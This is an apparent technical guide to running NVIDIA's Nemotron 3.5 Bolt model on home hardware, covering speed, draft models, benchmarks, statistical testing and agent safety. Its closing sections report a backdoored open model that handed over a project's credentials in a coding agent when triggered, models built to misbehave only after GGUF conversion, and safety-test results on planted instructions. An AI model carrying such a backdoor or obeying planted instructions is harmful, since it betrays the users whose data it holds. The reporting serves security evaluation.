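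Unsloth's guide limits MP4 clips to two minutes. The software can take up to 128 frames at 1080p and one frame per second, or up to 256 frames at 720p and two frames per second. The 720p setting is better for brief events and the 1080p setting for small text, although the software has to shrink the frames in both cases. 256 frames fit in the full context only if each takes at most 512 tokens, about half of what a 720p frame would need at full size if each token covers 32 by 32 pixels.

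The context length often restricts clips more than the frame limit does. At 256 tokens per frame, a 4K context holds at most 16 frames, with no room for the question or the answer. A 32K context could hold a two-minute clip at one frame per second, but it would leave only about 2,000 tokens for the reply, so clips of 30 to 60 seconds are more realistic.

According to Unsloth, NVIDIA hasn't recommended sampling settings for Bolt. These settings control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. A lower temperature favours the most likely tokens, and top-p removes the least likely ones. Unsloth's examples keep llama.cpp's defaults. For Lightning, NVIDIA recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, according to the model card that FriendliAI reproduces. Those are reasonable values to try with Bolt for open-ended work. For sorting or extracting data, where the same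 input should always give the same answer, a temperature of 0 is better, and Bartlett used it for his classification test.

### How fast it can run

The time needed to read the weights for one token sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Bolt reads about 5 GB per token. The weights outside the selectable experts come to 4.4 GB on Bartlett's card, and every token uses all of them. The nine experts chosen in each layer add 0.44 GB, and the Mamba state adds nearly 0.2 GB.

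| Machine | Memory bandwidth | Ceiling, tokens per second | Realistic speed, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 936 GB/s | 187 | 90, measured by Bartlett |
| RTX 5090 | 1,792 GB/s | 358 | about 170, estimated |
| DGX Spark | 273 GB/s | 55 | about 19 to 26, estimated |

Bartlett measured 90 tokens per second without a draft model, which is 48% of the ceiling. The estimate for the RTX 5090 and the upper estimate for the DGX Spark are based on the same percentage.

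The lower estimate for the DGX Spark is based on a larger model, Nemotron 3 Super. *Nemotron-3-Super 120B on GB10*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, reports 14.4 tokens per second for that model in llama.cpp. With the 66 GB file the post recommends, the machine reads roughly 6.6 GB per token, so it reached about 35% of its ceiling. The post describes an early build, and newer software may be faster.

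A reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens takes just under a minute at 90 tokens per second and more than four minutes at 20. A DGX Spark has plenty of memory for Bolt, but an old gaming card is probably several times as fast. Bartlett put the median price of a used RTX 3090 at $1,580, based on 226 eBay sales between 25 October and 6 November.

With the f16 cache, long contexts slow Bolt down only a little. Each token took 11.0 milliseconds at a depth of 4,096 tokens and 12.1 at 102,400. Reading the extra 0.8 GB of cache would take at least 0.9 milliseconds, which accounts for most of the difference. With the Q8_0 cache, the longer context added 5.3 milliseconds even though the cache was about half as large, so converting the compressed numbers probably takes more time than the smaller cache saves.

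Bolt also has to process the prompt before it can write. Bartlett's card processed a 4,096-token prompt at about 1,600 tokens per second. At that rate, 100,000 tokens would take just over a minute, and probably longer in practice because processing tends to slow down as the context fills. The server can usually reuse its work on earlier text and process only what is new, but changing something near the start of the conversation, such as the time of day in the instructions, can force it to process everything again.

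### How the draft model speeds up output

Bolt reads nearly the same amount of data to check several tokens as to write one, and speculative decoding takes advantage of this. The draft model, DSpark, proposes the next few tokens, and Bolt computes its own probabilities for all of them in a single pass. The software accepts proposals from left to right until it rejects one. It then takes a replacement from Bolt's probabilities and discards the remaining proposals.

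If Bolt gives a proposed token probability p and the draft model gives it q, the software accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. If it rejects the token, it picks a replacement from the tokens to which Bolt gave a higher probability than the draft model did. The resulting text has the same distribution as text from Bolt alone, so a poor draft model slows generation without reducing quality.

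If the draft model proposes k tokens and each has a chance a of acceptance, one pass produces on average:

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ tokens

With three proposals and a 70% chance, that is 2.5 tokens. Bolt has to process four positions, which may all use different experts, so it reads up to about 6.4 GB instead of 5. Three runs of the draft model add about 2.5 GB. The total is 8.9 GB for 2.5 tokens, or 3.5 GB each, so output could be about 1.4 times as fast. With a 40% chance of acceptance, a pass produces only 1.6 tokens and reads 5.5 GB for each, so Bolt would be slower than without the draft model. (Some draft models propose all their tokens in one run, which improves both results.)

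*TensorRT Edge-LLM으로 DGX Spark에서 Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 실행하기* (2026), a Korean summary of an NVIDIA tutorial, reports that DSpark made Lightning's output 1.45 to 1.73 times as fast on a DGX Spark. NVIDIA tested one request at a time and limited each answer to 128 tokens. A similar gain would bring Bolt to between 28 and 45 tokens per second on that machine. Bolt's gain could be quite different, though, because Lightning has a third as many active parameters and its own draft model.

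The draft model is least useful in these situations:

- **Long prompts with short answers.** In NVIDIA's test, the delay before the first token hardly changed, because the draft model doesn't help with reading the prompt.
- **Unpredictable text.** Code and structured data contain many tokens that are easy to guess. Fiction at a high temperature contains fewer, so Bolt rejects more proposals.
- **Many simultaneous requests.** The server already processes several tokens each time it reads the weights, so it has less spare capacity for checking proposals. Lightning's model card recommends DSpark for low numbers of simultaneous requests.
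- **A nearly full card.** If the draft model pushes other data into system memory, it can cost far more time than it saves.

Unsloth's llama.cpp commands load only the model and the projector, not a draft model. llama.cpp has options for speculative decoding. NVIDIA's instructions use `--spec-type` to choose a method and `--spec-draft-n-max` to limit the number of proposals, but their example is for a different model and method. Running `llama-server --help` shows whether the installed version accepts DSpark. To measure the speedup, a user can run the same few tasks with and without the draft model and compare the speeds the server reports.

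### Common failures and their signs

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The program stops while loading, or when the first picture arrives, with an "out of memory" message | The weights, cache and extra files exceed the card's memory | Shorten the context, leave out the draft model, use one slot or choose a smaller file |
| Bolt works but is several times slower than expected, and the card's memory is full | Some of the data has spilled into system memory | Free memory as above, and check how many layers are on the card |
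| Bolt can't see a picture, or describes something else | The projector is missing or belongs to another model | Download the projector from the same page as the model |
| Turn or reasoning markers appear as text, or Bolt goes on to write the user's next message | The chat template is wrong | Remove any custom template and use the one in the model file |
| Bolt forgets the start of a conversation, or stops in the middle of its reasoning | The context is too short, or a program has cut it | Raise the context in both the server and the chat program |
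| The program reports a "wrong shape" or an unknown format while loading | The software doesn't support the file | Update the software or use a file made for it |
| Another program can't connect to the server | The port is different | Set the port explicitly |

Spilling is easy to miss because it may not produce an error message. On Windows, NVIDIA's driver can move data into system memory when the card is full, and Task Manager then shows rising use of "shared GPU memory". As an example of the slowdown, Chan's *Nemotron-Cascade 2 for Local AI in 2026* reports that a different Nemotron model, with 30 billion parameters, ran at 187 tokens per second on a 24 GB card and at 10 to 11 on a 16 GB card.

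How much Bolt slows down should depend on which weights you move to system memory, which a typical desktop PC reads at about 80 GB/s. Moving 1 GB of the weights that every token uses would add 12.5 milliseconds per token, more than doubling the 11 milliseconds that Bartlett's card needs. Moving experts should slow it much less because each token uses few of them. With about 6 GB of experts in system memory, Bolt should fit on a 16 GB card, and the extra reading would take only about 2 milliseconds per token. The real slowdown would be larger because the central processor also needs time to unpack 2-bit weights. llama.cpp's `--n-cpu-moe` option moves experts this way and is worth trying on a smaller card before buying new hardware.

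A software limit can cause an out-of-memory error even when the machine has enough memory. In *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-NVFP4 on single DGX Spark*, another post on NVIDIA's forum, a user found that NVIDIA's packaged server software would use only half of the machine's 128 GB, so a 75 GB model failed to load. Bolt would fit within that limit on the same machine, but a similar limit on a 32 GB laptop would prevent it from loading.

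The wrong projector can also load without a warning. llama.cpp checks that the projector's vectors are the right length for the language model, which catches files from most unrelated models. Super VL's projector would pass this check. But NVIDIA retrained the projector for Bolt, so using Super VL's with Bolt would probably produce vague or wrong descriptions.

Truncation can happen in several places. llama.cpp can adjust some settings to fit the available memory, so Bartlett used `--fit off` to make sure he got the context length he had asked for. A chat program may have its own, lower limit and drop the oldest messages without warning. The server prints its context length when it starts, which helps to show where the truncation happens.

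A "wrong shape" error can come from using a file in a program other than the one it was made for. *Nemotron-3-Super 120B on GB10* reports this error from opening an Ollama file in llama.cpp. Ollama had arranged the expert weights differently, and llama.cpp expected a length of 4,096 where the file had 1,024. A separate download made for llama.cpp solved the problem.

llama.cpp recently changed its server's default port from 8080 to 9931, so connection errors are likely after an upgrade. Programs set up for port 8080 can't connect unless the command that starts the server sets that port, as the one above does.

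If Bolt outputs gibberish from the first token, CUDA may be the cause. longform.social's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B GGUF* attributes nonsense output from low-bit files to a bug in CUDA 13.2 and recommends version 13.1. The page isn't authoritative, and NVIDIA may have fixed the bug since, so updating CUDA and llama.cpp is a better first step than downgrading.

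## How well it performs and how to test that

There is little public evidence about the quality of Bolt's answers. NVIDIA's technical report has a benchmark table, Bartlett tested the model on one task of his own, and a score from an outside index has circulated second-hand. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Bolt with its main rivals on a broad set of tests at the precision people use at home. A buyer will probably learn more by testing Bolt on 200 tasks from their own work.

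### Reading the published scores

NVIDIA offers Bolt in 16-bit and 2-bit versions, so the first thing to check about any score in its table is which version produced it. Results for the smaller Bolt E4B show how much this can matter. A Korean summary, *NVIDIA, 4GB VRAM에서 동작하는 대화형 에이전트용 소형 모델 Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B* (2026), reports that NVIDIA compared Bolt E4B with Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B on 21 benchmarks. The 16-bit version came first on 15 of them. The 4-bit version, which people download, came first on 11, but on none of the four tests of multi-turn tool use.

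The choice of comparison model also matters. NVIDIA says Bolt E4B uses up to 80% fewer output tokens than Qwen3.5-4B in reasoning mode, which averaged 3,604 tokens per answer. Bolt E4B uses 14% fewer than Gemma 4 E4B, the model NVIDIA built it from.

Bartlett's test appears to be the only independent one so far of the larger Bolt's answer quality. His own agent classifies each incoming request by filling in three fields. He gave Bolt 47 requests from a fixed set he had used since August, and counted an answer as correct only if all three fields matched exactly. He ran the whole set twice, using NVIDIA's IQ2_XXS file with reasoning off. In September he had reported results for two other models on what appears to be the same set, in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field* (2026).

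| Model | Correct out of 47 |
|---|---|
| Bolt, 2-bit | 22 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 22 (23 with an older llama.cpp) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 4-bit | 19 |
| Bonsai 2 27B, a compressed Qwen3.8-27B | 12 |

Bolt scored 47%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. This understates how often it gets individual fields right, because one wrong field makes the whole answer count as wrong. A model that gets each of the three fields right 78% of the time, with independent errors, would get all three right only 47% of the time.

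Bartlett concluded that Bolt offers a longer context window but is "not a smarter model" than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. That is a fair reading of the tie, but a small test of short requests can't prove it.

The Bonsai result shows that compressing a model to low precision can break one skill and leave others intact. PrismML made Bonsai 2 by reducing Qwen3.8-27B to a 7.2 GB file, about 2.1 bits per weight. The seven-answer drop came entirely from one field, which the compressed model got wrong in the same way each time.

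### The Intelligence Index and its versions

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests language models, gave Lightning 24 points on its Intelligence Index when NVIDIA released the model on 11 August. The same model scores 6 points on version 5.0.1 of the index. The index combines several benchmarks into one number, and the score fell not because Lightning got worse but because the company regularly replaces the benchmarks with harder ones.

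Older models show the same effect. Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (4 June 2026) lists scores of 36.0 for Nemotron 3 Super and 33.3 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. By August, their scores had fallen to 26 and 24. The changelog on Artificial Analysis' home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, lists version 4.2 on 4 September and version 4.3 on 7 September. Version 4.3 replaced a banking customer-service test with one on office software and switched to a new edition of Terminal-Bench.

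This history makes it hard to interpret the scores that have circulated for Bolt and its parent. Artificial Analysis reportedly gave Bolt 21.4 and Super VL 26.5, but the version is unclear, and the meaning of the scores depends on it:

- On version 5.0.1, Bolt would have more than three times Lightning's score. That would be a surprisingly large gap, since in August even the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super was only two points ahead of Lightning.
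- On the August version, Bolt would be below Lightning, a model with less than half as many parameters, and Super VL would be about level with Nemotron 3 Super.

A version between those two would explain the numbers better. Version 4.3 is only a guess, though a reasonable one, because it came out five weeks before Bolt. Until the version is known, the score of 21.4 can't be reliably compared with another model's.

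The two scores can still be compared if both come from the same version. Bolt's score would then be 81% of Super VL's. Puzzle-75B, at 16 bits, scored at least 89% of what its parent did on every test. Two-bit storage could explain Bolt's larger loss, but so could harder tests. Artificial Analysis used the 4-bit weights that NVIDIA recommends when it tested Nemotron 3 Ultra, so it may well have tested Bolt at two bits.

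### What version 5 measures

Version 5.0 has nine tests in four categories of equal weight. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes them:

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Complete office projects and produce files | 91 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows in online business software | 657 | 5% |
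| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions from a long PDF | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change code in open-source projects | 132 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks on a command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Complete scientific tasks on a command line | 70 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve problems with a formula, a number or a short program | 40 | 10% |
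| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts without inventing them | 3,000 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer difficult reasoning and knowledge questions | 1,000 | 10% |

The scoring is strict. In AutomationBench-AA, a task scores zero if the model breaks any rule it was given, and in FrontierCode, a change scores zero if it fails any essential check. GDP.pdf gives credit only if an answer meets every requirement. This is realistic for an agent, since a program that is 90% correct may not run. But it also pushes small models towards the bottom of the scale, where they are hard to tell apart. Lightning scores 6 on Artificial Analysis, and the median for comparable open-weight models is only 8.

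The choice of tasks adds some uncertainty. Suppose a model passes a fifth of the tasks in the four coding and science tests. Replacing the tasks in those four tests alone with equally hard ones would shift the overall index by about 1.2 points (one standard error). A gap of one or two points between models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

The index is most relevant to agent work, because the model has tools in six of the nine tests, which make up 70% of the score. Bolt is likely to be weak on the knowledge tests, since pruning seems to remove obscure facts. AA-Omniscience gives 10% of the index to correct answers and 5% to avoiding false ones, so a model that has lost a fact can still protect part of its score by declining to answer.

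The index is mostly in English and mostly text. Artificial Analysis tests image input separately, so a high score would be no evidence that Bolt can read a scanned invoice or a screenshot.

Running the whole index at home isn't practical. Lightning read 3.84 billion tokens and wrote 77.8 million to complete it. At the 90 tokens per second that Bartlett measured for Bolt, writing that much would take ten days, not counting the time to read the prompts.

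### Rivals that fit in the same memory

The most useful published comparison of models in this class covers Lightning and several other open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B and Google's Gemma 4 26B, but not Bolt. According to the copy of the model card in Interfaze's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B BF16*, NVIDIA ran every model itself with the same testing software, so some scores differ from those the other companies publish.

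| Test | Lightning | Qwen3.6 35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 51.6 | 70.1 | 57.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (the same in several programming languages) | 39.3 | 63.4 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 24.6 | 44.4 | 37.2 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 32.6 | 35.3 | 40.3 |
| PinchBench (agent tasks) | 85.4 | 88.1 | 74.7 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 71.9 | 63.7 | 77.3 |
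| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 52.0 | 61.1 | 57.6 |

Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma each beat Lightning on six of the seven tests, though not the same six. The comparison is more credible because NVIDIA had no reason to flatter its competitors. Qwen3.6 35B is the model Bolt has to beat for coding agents, while Gemma is the better comparison for work that depends on following instructions exactly.

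These scores are for Lightning at 16 bits. Rounding to four bits never lowered its score by as much as three points on the tests compared earlier, so it probably wouldn't change rankings where the gap is 15 or 20 points, but it might change closer ones.

Scores from different testers are much less comparable. NVIDIA reports 70.1% for Qwen3.6 35B on SWE-bench Verified, but Maniac measured only 30% for a 4-bit version of the same model. Rounding to four bits rarely lowers a score by anything near 40 points, so most of the gap must come from differences in the tests, such as their tools, time limits or choice of tasks. If someone else reports 45% for Bolt on SWE-bench Verified, you can't tell from that number alone whether Bolt is better or worse than Qwen.

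Google's Gemma 4 31B also belongs in any comparison. It would take up about 17 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, so it fits on a 24 GB card. In June, it scored 39.2 on Artificial Analysis's index, 3.2 points more than Nemotron 3 Super on the same version. NVIDIA made Bolt by compressing Super VL, which has the same dimensions as Nemotron 3 Super, so Bolt comes from a line of 120-billion-parameter models that the much smaller Gemma had already outscored. NVIDIA trained Super VL further before compressing it, which may have closed the gap.

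The other is Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released on 14 August. *Qwen3.8-27B requirements* (Popular AI, 2026) describes it as a model for text, images and video with a context window of 262,144 tokens, twice the length of Bolt's. At four bits it runs on an RTX 3090, although long contexts will need more memory. It isn't a mixture of experts, so it should generate text much more slowly than Bolt.

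The older Qwen3.5 35B A3B is also a strong competitor, scoring 30 with reasoning on version 4.1.1 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 35B A3B vs Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5*. Nemotron 3 Super scored 26 in August, probably on the same version or a close one. On the available evidence, Bolt's extra parameters are no reason to assume that it is better than a good 4-bit model with 27 to 35 billion parameters.

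### Testing Bolt on your own work

A fair test gives Bolt and one rival the same tasks under the same conditions and records how each does on every task. It can be set up as follows:

1. Take about 200 tasks from past work, such as bugs that someone has since fixed or invoices with known totals. Before running anything, write down what counts as success for each task. Leave out tasks that you used to improve the instructions, because the instructions already fit them.
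2. Test the exact files you would use. For a 24 GB card, that might be NVIDIA's 2-bit Bolt and a 4-bit Qwen3.6 35B. Use one version of llama.cpp for both, since a change of version altered one of Qwen's 47 results in Bartlett's test.
3. Give both models the same tools, instructions, documents and maximum number of steps. The chat template is an exception, because each model needs its own.
4. Set the same limit on output, including reasoning, and count an unfinished task as a failure. The limit needs to be realistic. A limit of 2,000 tokens would have cut off a typical answer from Qwen3.5-4B in NVIDIA's Bolt E4B comparison.
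5. Fix the sampling settings in advance. Since NVIDIA recommends none for Bolt, try a few values on spare tasks and spend as much effort on tuning the rival.
6. Before each attempt, restore all files and accounts to their original state. Use automatic checks where possible. If a person has to judge the answers, hide which model wrote them.

Tokens aren't quite a fair unit for the output limit, because models divide text into tokens differently. If waiting time matters more than token use, the test can instead allow each task the same number of minutes on the same machine. A faster model can then generate more reasoning in that time.

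Anyone who wants to use Bolt for pictures needs to include picture tasks in the test set and score them separately. Some of these should have small text or cluttered pages, where Bolt is most likely to fail. It is also worth comparing Bolt's results with reasoning on and off. If Bolt sorts emails just as well without reasoning, users don't need to wait for it to reason.

Before his test, Bartlett wrote down 13 predictions about Bolt and published them where he couldn't change them unnoticed. Five were wrong. Writing down the result you expect, and what you will do if you don't get it, makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome outcome.

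One machine can handle the work. If Bolt writes 10,000 tokens per task at 90 tokens per second, 200 tasks take a little over six hours, plus the time to process prompts and run tools.

Developers who prefer standard benchmarks can start from the test recipes that NVIDIA published for Lightning. These recipes specify the prompts, settings, scoring rules and the software containers in which the tests run. The settings for parsing tool calls may need to change for Bolt. The resulting scores would be easier to compare with NVIDIA's table for Lightning, Qwen and Gemma than scores from an unrelated test harness.

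### Deciding whether the difference is real

Suppose Bolt solves 120 of the 200 tasks and the rival solves 108. Bolt leads by 60% to 54%. The results for individual tasks are:

| | Rival solved it | Rival failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Bolt solved it** | 88 | 32 |
| **Bolt failed** | 20 | 60 |

Only the 52 tasks that exactly one model solved help to separate the two models, since both solved another 88 and both failed the remaining 60. If the models were equally good, each of the 52 tasks would be as likely to go to one as to the other, like a coin toss. We therefore need to know how often 52 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as the observed 32 to 20.

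This is McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar. With b for the tasks that only Bolt solved and c for those that only the rival solved, the usual approximation is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here that gives (12 − 1)² / 52 = 121 / 52 = 2.33, which corresponds to a probability, or p-value, of about 0.13. Counting the coin tosses exactly gives the same result. Two equally good models would produce a gap this large in about one test in eight, so Bolt's lead could easily be chance. (Some calculators leave out the − 1, which gives about 0.10.)

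Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05. With 52 tasks that only one of the two models solved, the split would have to be at least 34 to 18, a lead of 16 tasks, to meet that threshold.

A p-value of 0.13 doesn't mean that there is a 13% chance the models are equal, and it doesn't show that they are equal. A confidence interval makes this clearer. The standard error of the difference is:

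√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With n = 200 tasks, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval for Bolt's lead over the rival is about 6 ± 7 points, from 1 point behind to 13 points ahead.

Recording results by task makes the test more sensitive. With only the totals, 120 and 108, the standard error would be 4.9 points, because the calculation would have to allow for one model getting easier tasks. Both models did the same tasks, so comparing their results task by task removes that source of error.

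The same reasoning applies to Bartlett's scores. Bolt beat Qwen3.8-27B by three answers, and no arrangement of the individual results could make that lead convincing. Even if Bolt had got every answer right that Qwen did, plus three more, the p-value would be 0.25. For Bonsai's seven-answer loss, the strength of the evidence depends on the individual results. The p-value would be about 0.02 if the compressed model gained no answers that the original had missed, but 0.09 if it gained three and lost ten.

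### If the result is unclear

More tasks would help, but detecting a small difference takes many of them. If Bolt really is 6 points better and the models disagree on 26% of tasks, as in the example, a test needs about 565 tasks for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. The number of tasks has to be set in advance, because someone who keeps adding tasks and recalculating until the result looks significant will eventually find a difference between two identical models.

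Repeating the same 200 tasks helps less. At a temperature above zero, a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so three attempts per task give a better estimate of how reliable it is. But counting those 600 attempts as 600 separate tasks would make the result look more certain than it is. Near-duplicate tasks cause the same problem. If 15 of the tasks that only Bolt solved were invoices with the same layout, they would be little more than one piece of evidence.

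Reading the 52 tasks on which the models disagreed can also show where each model does better. If most of Bolt's wins involve long documents and most of its losses involve code, the choice depends on which kind of work is more common. Any such pattern needs checking on new tasks, because almost any set of 52 results will contain some pattern by chance.

In this example, at least one of the two models solved 140 of the 200 tasks, or 70%. If a program can detect failures automatically, for example by running a test suite on repaired code, it can pass Bolt's failures to the rival and get close to that figure. On a 24 GB card this means unloading one model to load the other, so it is best to let Bolt finish the whole batch first. Using both models solves 20 more tasks than Bolt alone, while Bolt alone solves only 12 more than the rival, a difference that may be due to chance.

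## What to check before letting it act as an agent

Benchmarks measure how often an agent fails but not how much harm its failures do. A person can ignore a wrong answer in a chat, but an agent may already have sent an email or overwritten a file by the time anyone notices the mistake. The harm Bolt can do depends largely on which tools it has and on the program that carries out its requests.

### How a tool call works

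Bolt can only write text. The agent harness turns some of that text into actions. Suppose a shop uses Bolt for customer service and gives it one tool, which issues refunds. The harness describes the tool to the model in a form like this:

```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund all or part of an order.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
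      "amount_cents": {"type": "integer"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents"]
  }
}
```

An employee asks Bolt to refund €12.50 on order A-1047. The rest happens in four steps:

1. The harness sends the tool description and the employee's message to the server, and the chat template puts both into the context.
2. Bolt writes a request in the format it learned in training. The server finds the request in the output and converts it to a standard structure.
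3. The harness checks the request against the description and, if it is valid, calls the shop's payment system.
4. The harness adds the payment system's reply to the context and runs Bolt again. Bolt then answers the employee or requests another tool.

A correct request looks like this:

```json
{"name": "refund_order",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "A-1047", "amount_cents": 1250}}
```

This one is malformed:

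```json
{"name": "refund_order",
 "arguments": {"order": "A-1047", "amount_cents": "12.50"}}
```

The first field has the wrong name, and the amount is text in euros instead of a whole number of cents. A well-designed harness rejects the request and returns an error message, so Bolt can try again. llama.cpp can also prevent many such errors by allowing only tokens that fit the tool's description.

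Neither safeguard catches a request with an amount of 12500, which is valid and refunds €125. Only a person or a rule outside the model, such as a €50 limit in the refund program, would stop it. A test of tool calling therefore has to check the values as well as the format.

### What changes when the model runs locally

NVIDIA argues that open models give organizations control, security and privacy. Its examples are an insurer whose agent scans claims for signs of fraud and a lender whose agent reviews credit scores against the lender's own criteria. In both cases the model stays on the company's premises and the data stays private, which matters because claims and credit files contain information that a company may not be free to send to an outside provider. The examples use customized versions of Super VL, but the argument also applies to Bolt.

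Running the model locally keeps data on the machine only if the tools also keep it there. Unsloth lists web search among the tools that users can connect, and each search sends its query to an outside server, including any claimant's name the agent searches for. Unsloth's example command runs the model server at 127.0.0.1, which accepts connections only from the same computer. A server that listens on the whole office network needs a password or a firewall.

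The argument for caution is that the user takes over work that an online provider would otherwise do. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA that makes this point. Providers of closed models often filter requests and monitor for misuse, whereas open models often come as files without these safeguards. A provider can also withdraw a faulty model for everyone at once. NVIDIA can replace Bolt on its download page, but it can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

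A local model doesn't change on its own, so test results stay valid until the user changes the file, the software or the settings. The user also has to install security updates. NVIDIA offers a packaged version of Super VL that it updates with security patches every two weeks, but someone who runs Bolt in llama.cpp has to keep track of llama.cpp's updates.

A second model can replace part of a provider's filter. OpenRouter's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that checks both the input to a language model and its response, including images. At 4.5 bits per weight, it would need about 2.1 GiB. Bartlett's 24 GB card had only 1.8 GiB free with Bolt's full context loaded, so adding the filter would mean shortening Bolt's context, using a larger card or running the filter on the CPU. The filter also wouldn't catch a mistaken refund of €125, because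 the refund contains no harmful content.

### Checking where the file came from

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organizations to establish a model's origin before testing its behaviour. The best evidence is a cryptographic signature, which confirms that a file matches the one its publisher released. If there is no signature, the companies recommend recording the file's integrity as an open risk.

For Bolt, a user can at least compare a downloaded file's SHA-256 checksum with the one on the Hugging Face page. A match shows that the download is intact, but not that the publisher is trustworthy. Unsloth's files can't match NVIDIA's checksums because Unsloth changed them on purpose, so using them means trusting Unsloth as well.

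Behavioural tests can miss deliberate tampering. Markovic reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model, using a public dataset and a rented GPU. The researchers ran the model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, where it handed over a project's credentials when it encountered a trigger. A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have seen nothing wrong.

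The conversion to GGUF can hide an attack too. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich built models that behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved after conversion. In one test, conversion raised the share of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points. Tests of a 16-bit original therefore don't show that a compressed copy is safe, particularly one from an unknown publisher.

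### Safety tests of Bolt

NVIDIA's launch announcement doesn't mention any safety tests of Bolt, so the place to look for them is the model card on NVIDIA's download page. A safety result, like a benchmark score, needs to be labeled with the version tested, as the 4-bit scores are on NVIDIA's card for Lightning.

NVIDIA says in its safety card for Lightning that it used a guard model to exclude potentially harmful training data. This may make harmful answers less likely, but a description of the training data doesn't show how often the model gives them.

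The most direct evidence about Bolt comes from Scale AI, a company that sells training data and post-training services. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives results for Bolt and Lightning before and after extra safety training:

| Test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined requests to profile people | Bolt | 8% | 59% |
| Ignored planted instructions to waste tokens | Bolt | 47% | 93% |
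| Risk score on dangerous requests, reasoning off (lower is better) | Lightning | 56.4 | 38.1 |
| Risk score on dangerous requests, reasoning on (lower is better) | Lightning | 25.8 | 15.3 |

Profiling here means scoring or sorting people by traits the model guesses, such as religion or national origin. Scale AI wrote 260 profiling requests and paired each with a lawful version of the same task. Bolt completed 99.8% of the lawful versions both before and after the training, so it didn't improve by refusing more lawful requests.

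The 8% figure is directly relevant to NVIDIA's insurance and credit examples, because Scale AI lists lending and insurance among the areas where profiling matters most. If an employee asks which loan applicants are probably foreign-born, the lender can't rely on the standard Bolt to refuse.

The figure covers only risks that Scale AI chose because open models scored poorly on them or no public test existed, so it doesn't mean that Bolt declines only 8% of harmful requests in general. Scale AI also has a commercial interest in showing how much its training helps. It probably tested the 16-bit Bolt, because its post links to a repository without "GGUF" in the name and its training method needs weights that can change in small steps. The training cost only about $186, for 27 GPU-hours, but anyone who repeats it would still have to compress the result to two bits and test it again.

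Lightning's results suggest that the reasoning setting affects safety. Its risk score was more than twice as high with reasoning off. In another test, where requests lacked a necessary fact, its replies noted the gap 86% of the time with reasoning on and 37% with it off. Bolt may behave differently, but anyone who turns off reasoning to save time should run the safety tests in that mode.

### What compression does to refusals and tool calls

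Markovic reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without hurting its performance on tasks. One possible reason is that the sample text used to guide pruning and rounding contains few dangerous requests, so weights that matter mainly for refusing them look unimportant. Distillation has the same weakness, because the smaller model won't learn to refuse unless the training text includes requests that the larger one refuses.

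The damage from compression depends on the method and the number of bits. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong and colleagues compressed three language models with five methods and tested them for problems such as toxicity, unfairness and leaks of private data. The 4-bit models were about as trustworthy as the originals, and moderate quantization improved some results. Reducing the weights to three bits or pruning half of them made the models significantly worse. The study's pruned models didn't have the long retraining that Bolt did, so Bolt's pruning may have done less harm.

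*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (Kharinaev et al., 2025) tested four quantization methods on Llama and Mistral models. At four bits, no method was consistently the safest. At two bits, the safest methods were those that round several weights together, as IQ2_XXS does with groups of eight. This is mildly encouraging for Bolt, but the safest 2-bit method can still be less safe than 16 bits.

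The closest evidence on agents is *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong et al., 2025), which tested 15 models. Rounding to four bits lowered results by 1–3% on tool use and workflow planning, but by 10–15% on realistic applications. A rounded model can therefore do well on a test of single tool calls and still do worse on longer jobs.

There is little evidence on how well tool calls work below four bits. In Maniac's comparison, Unsloth's 2-bit Qwen file scored seven points lower on function calls than its 4-bit file. *NVIDIA, 4GB VRAM에서 동작하는 대화형 에이전트용 소형 모델 Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B* shows that the 16-bit version of the smaller Bolt E4B led on one of the four multi-turn tool tests and the 4-bit version led on none. That is a loss of only one lead, and rankings against rivals don't show how far a score fell.

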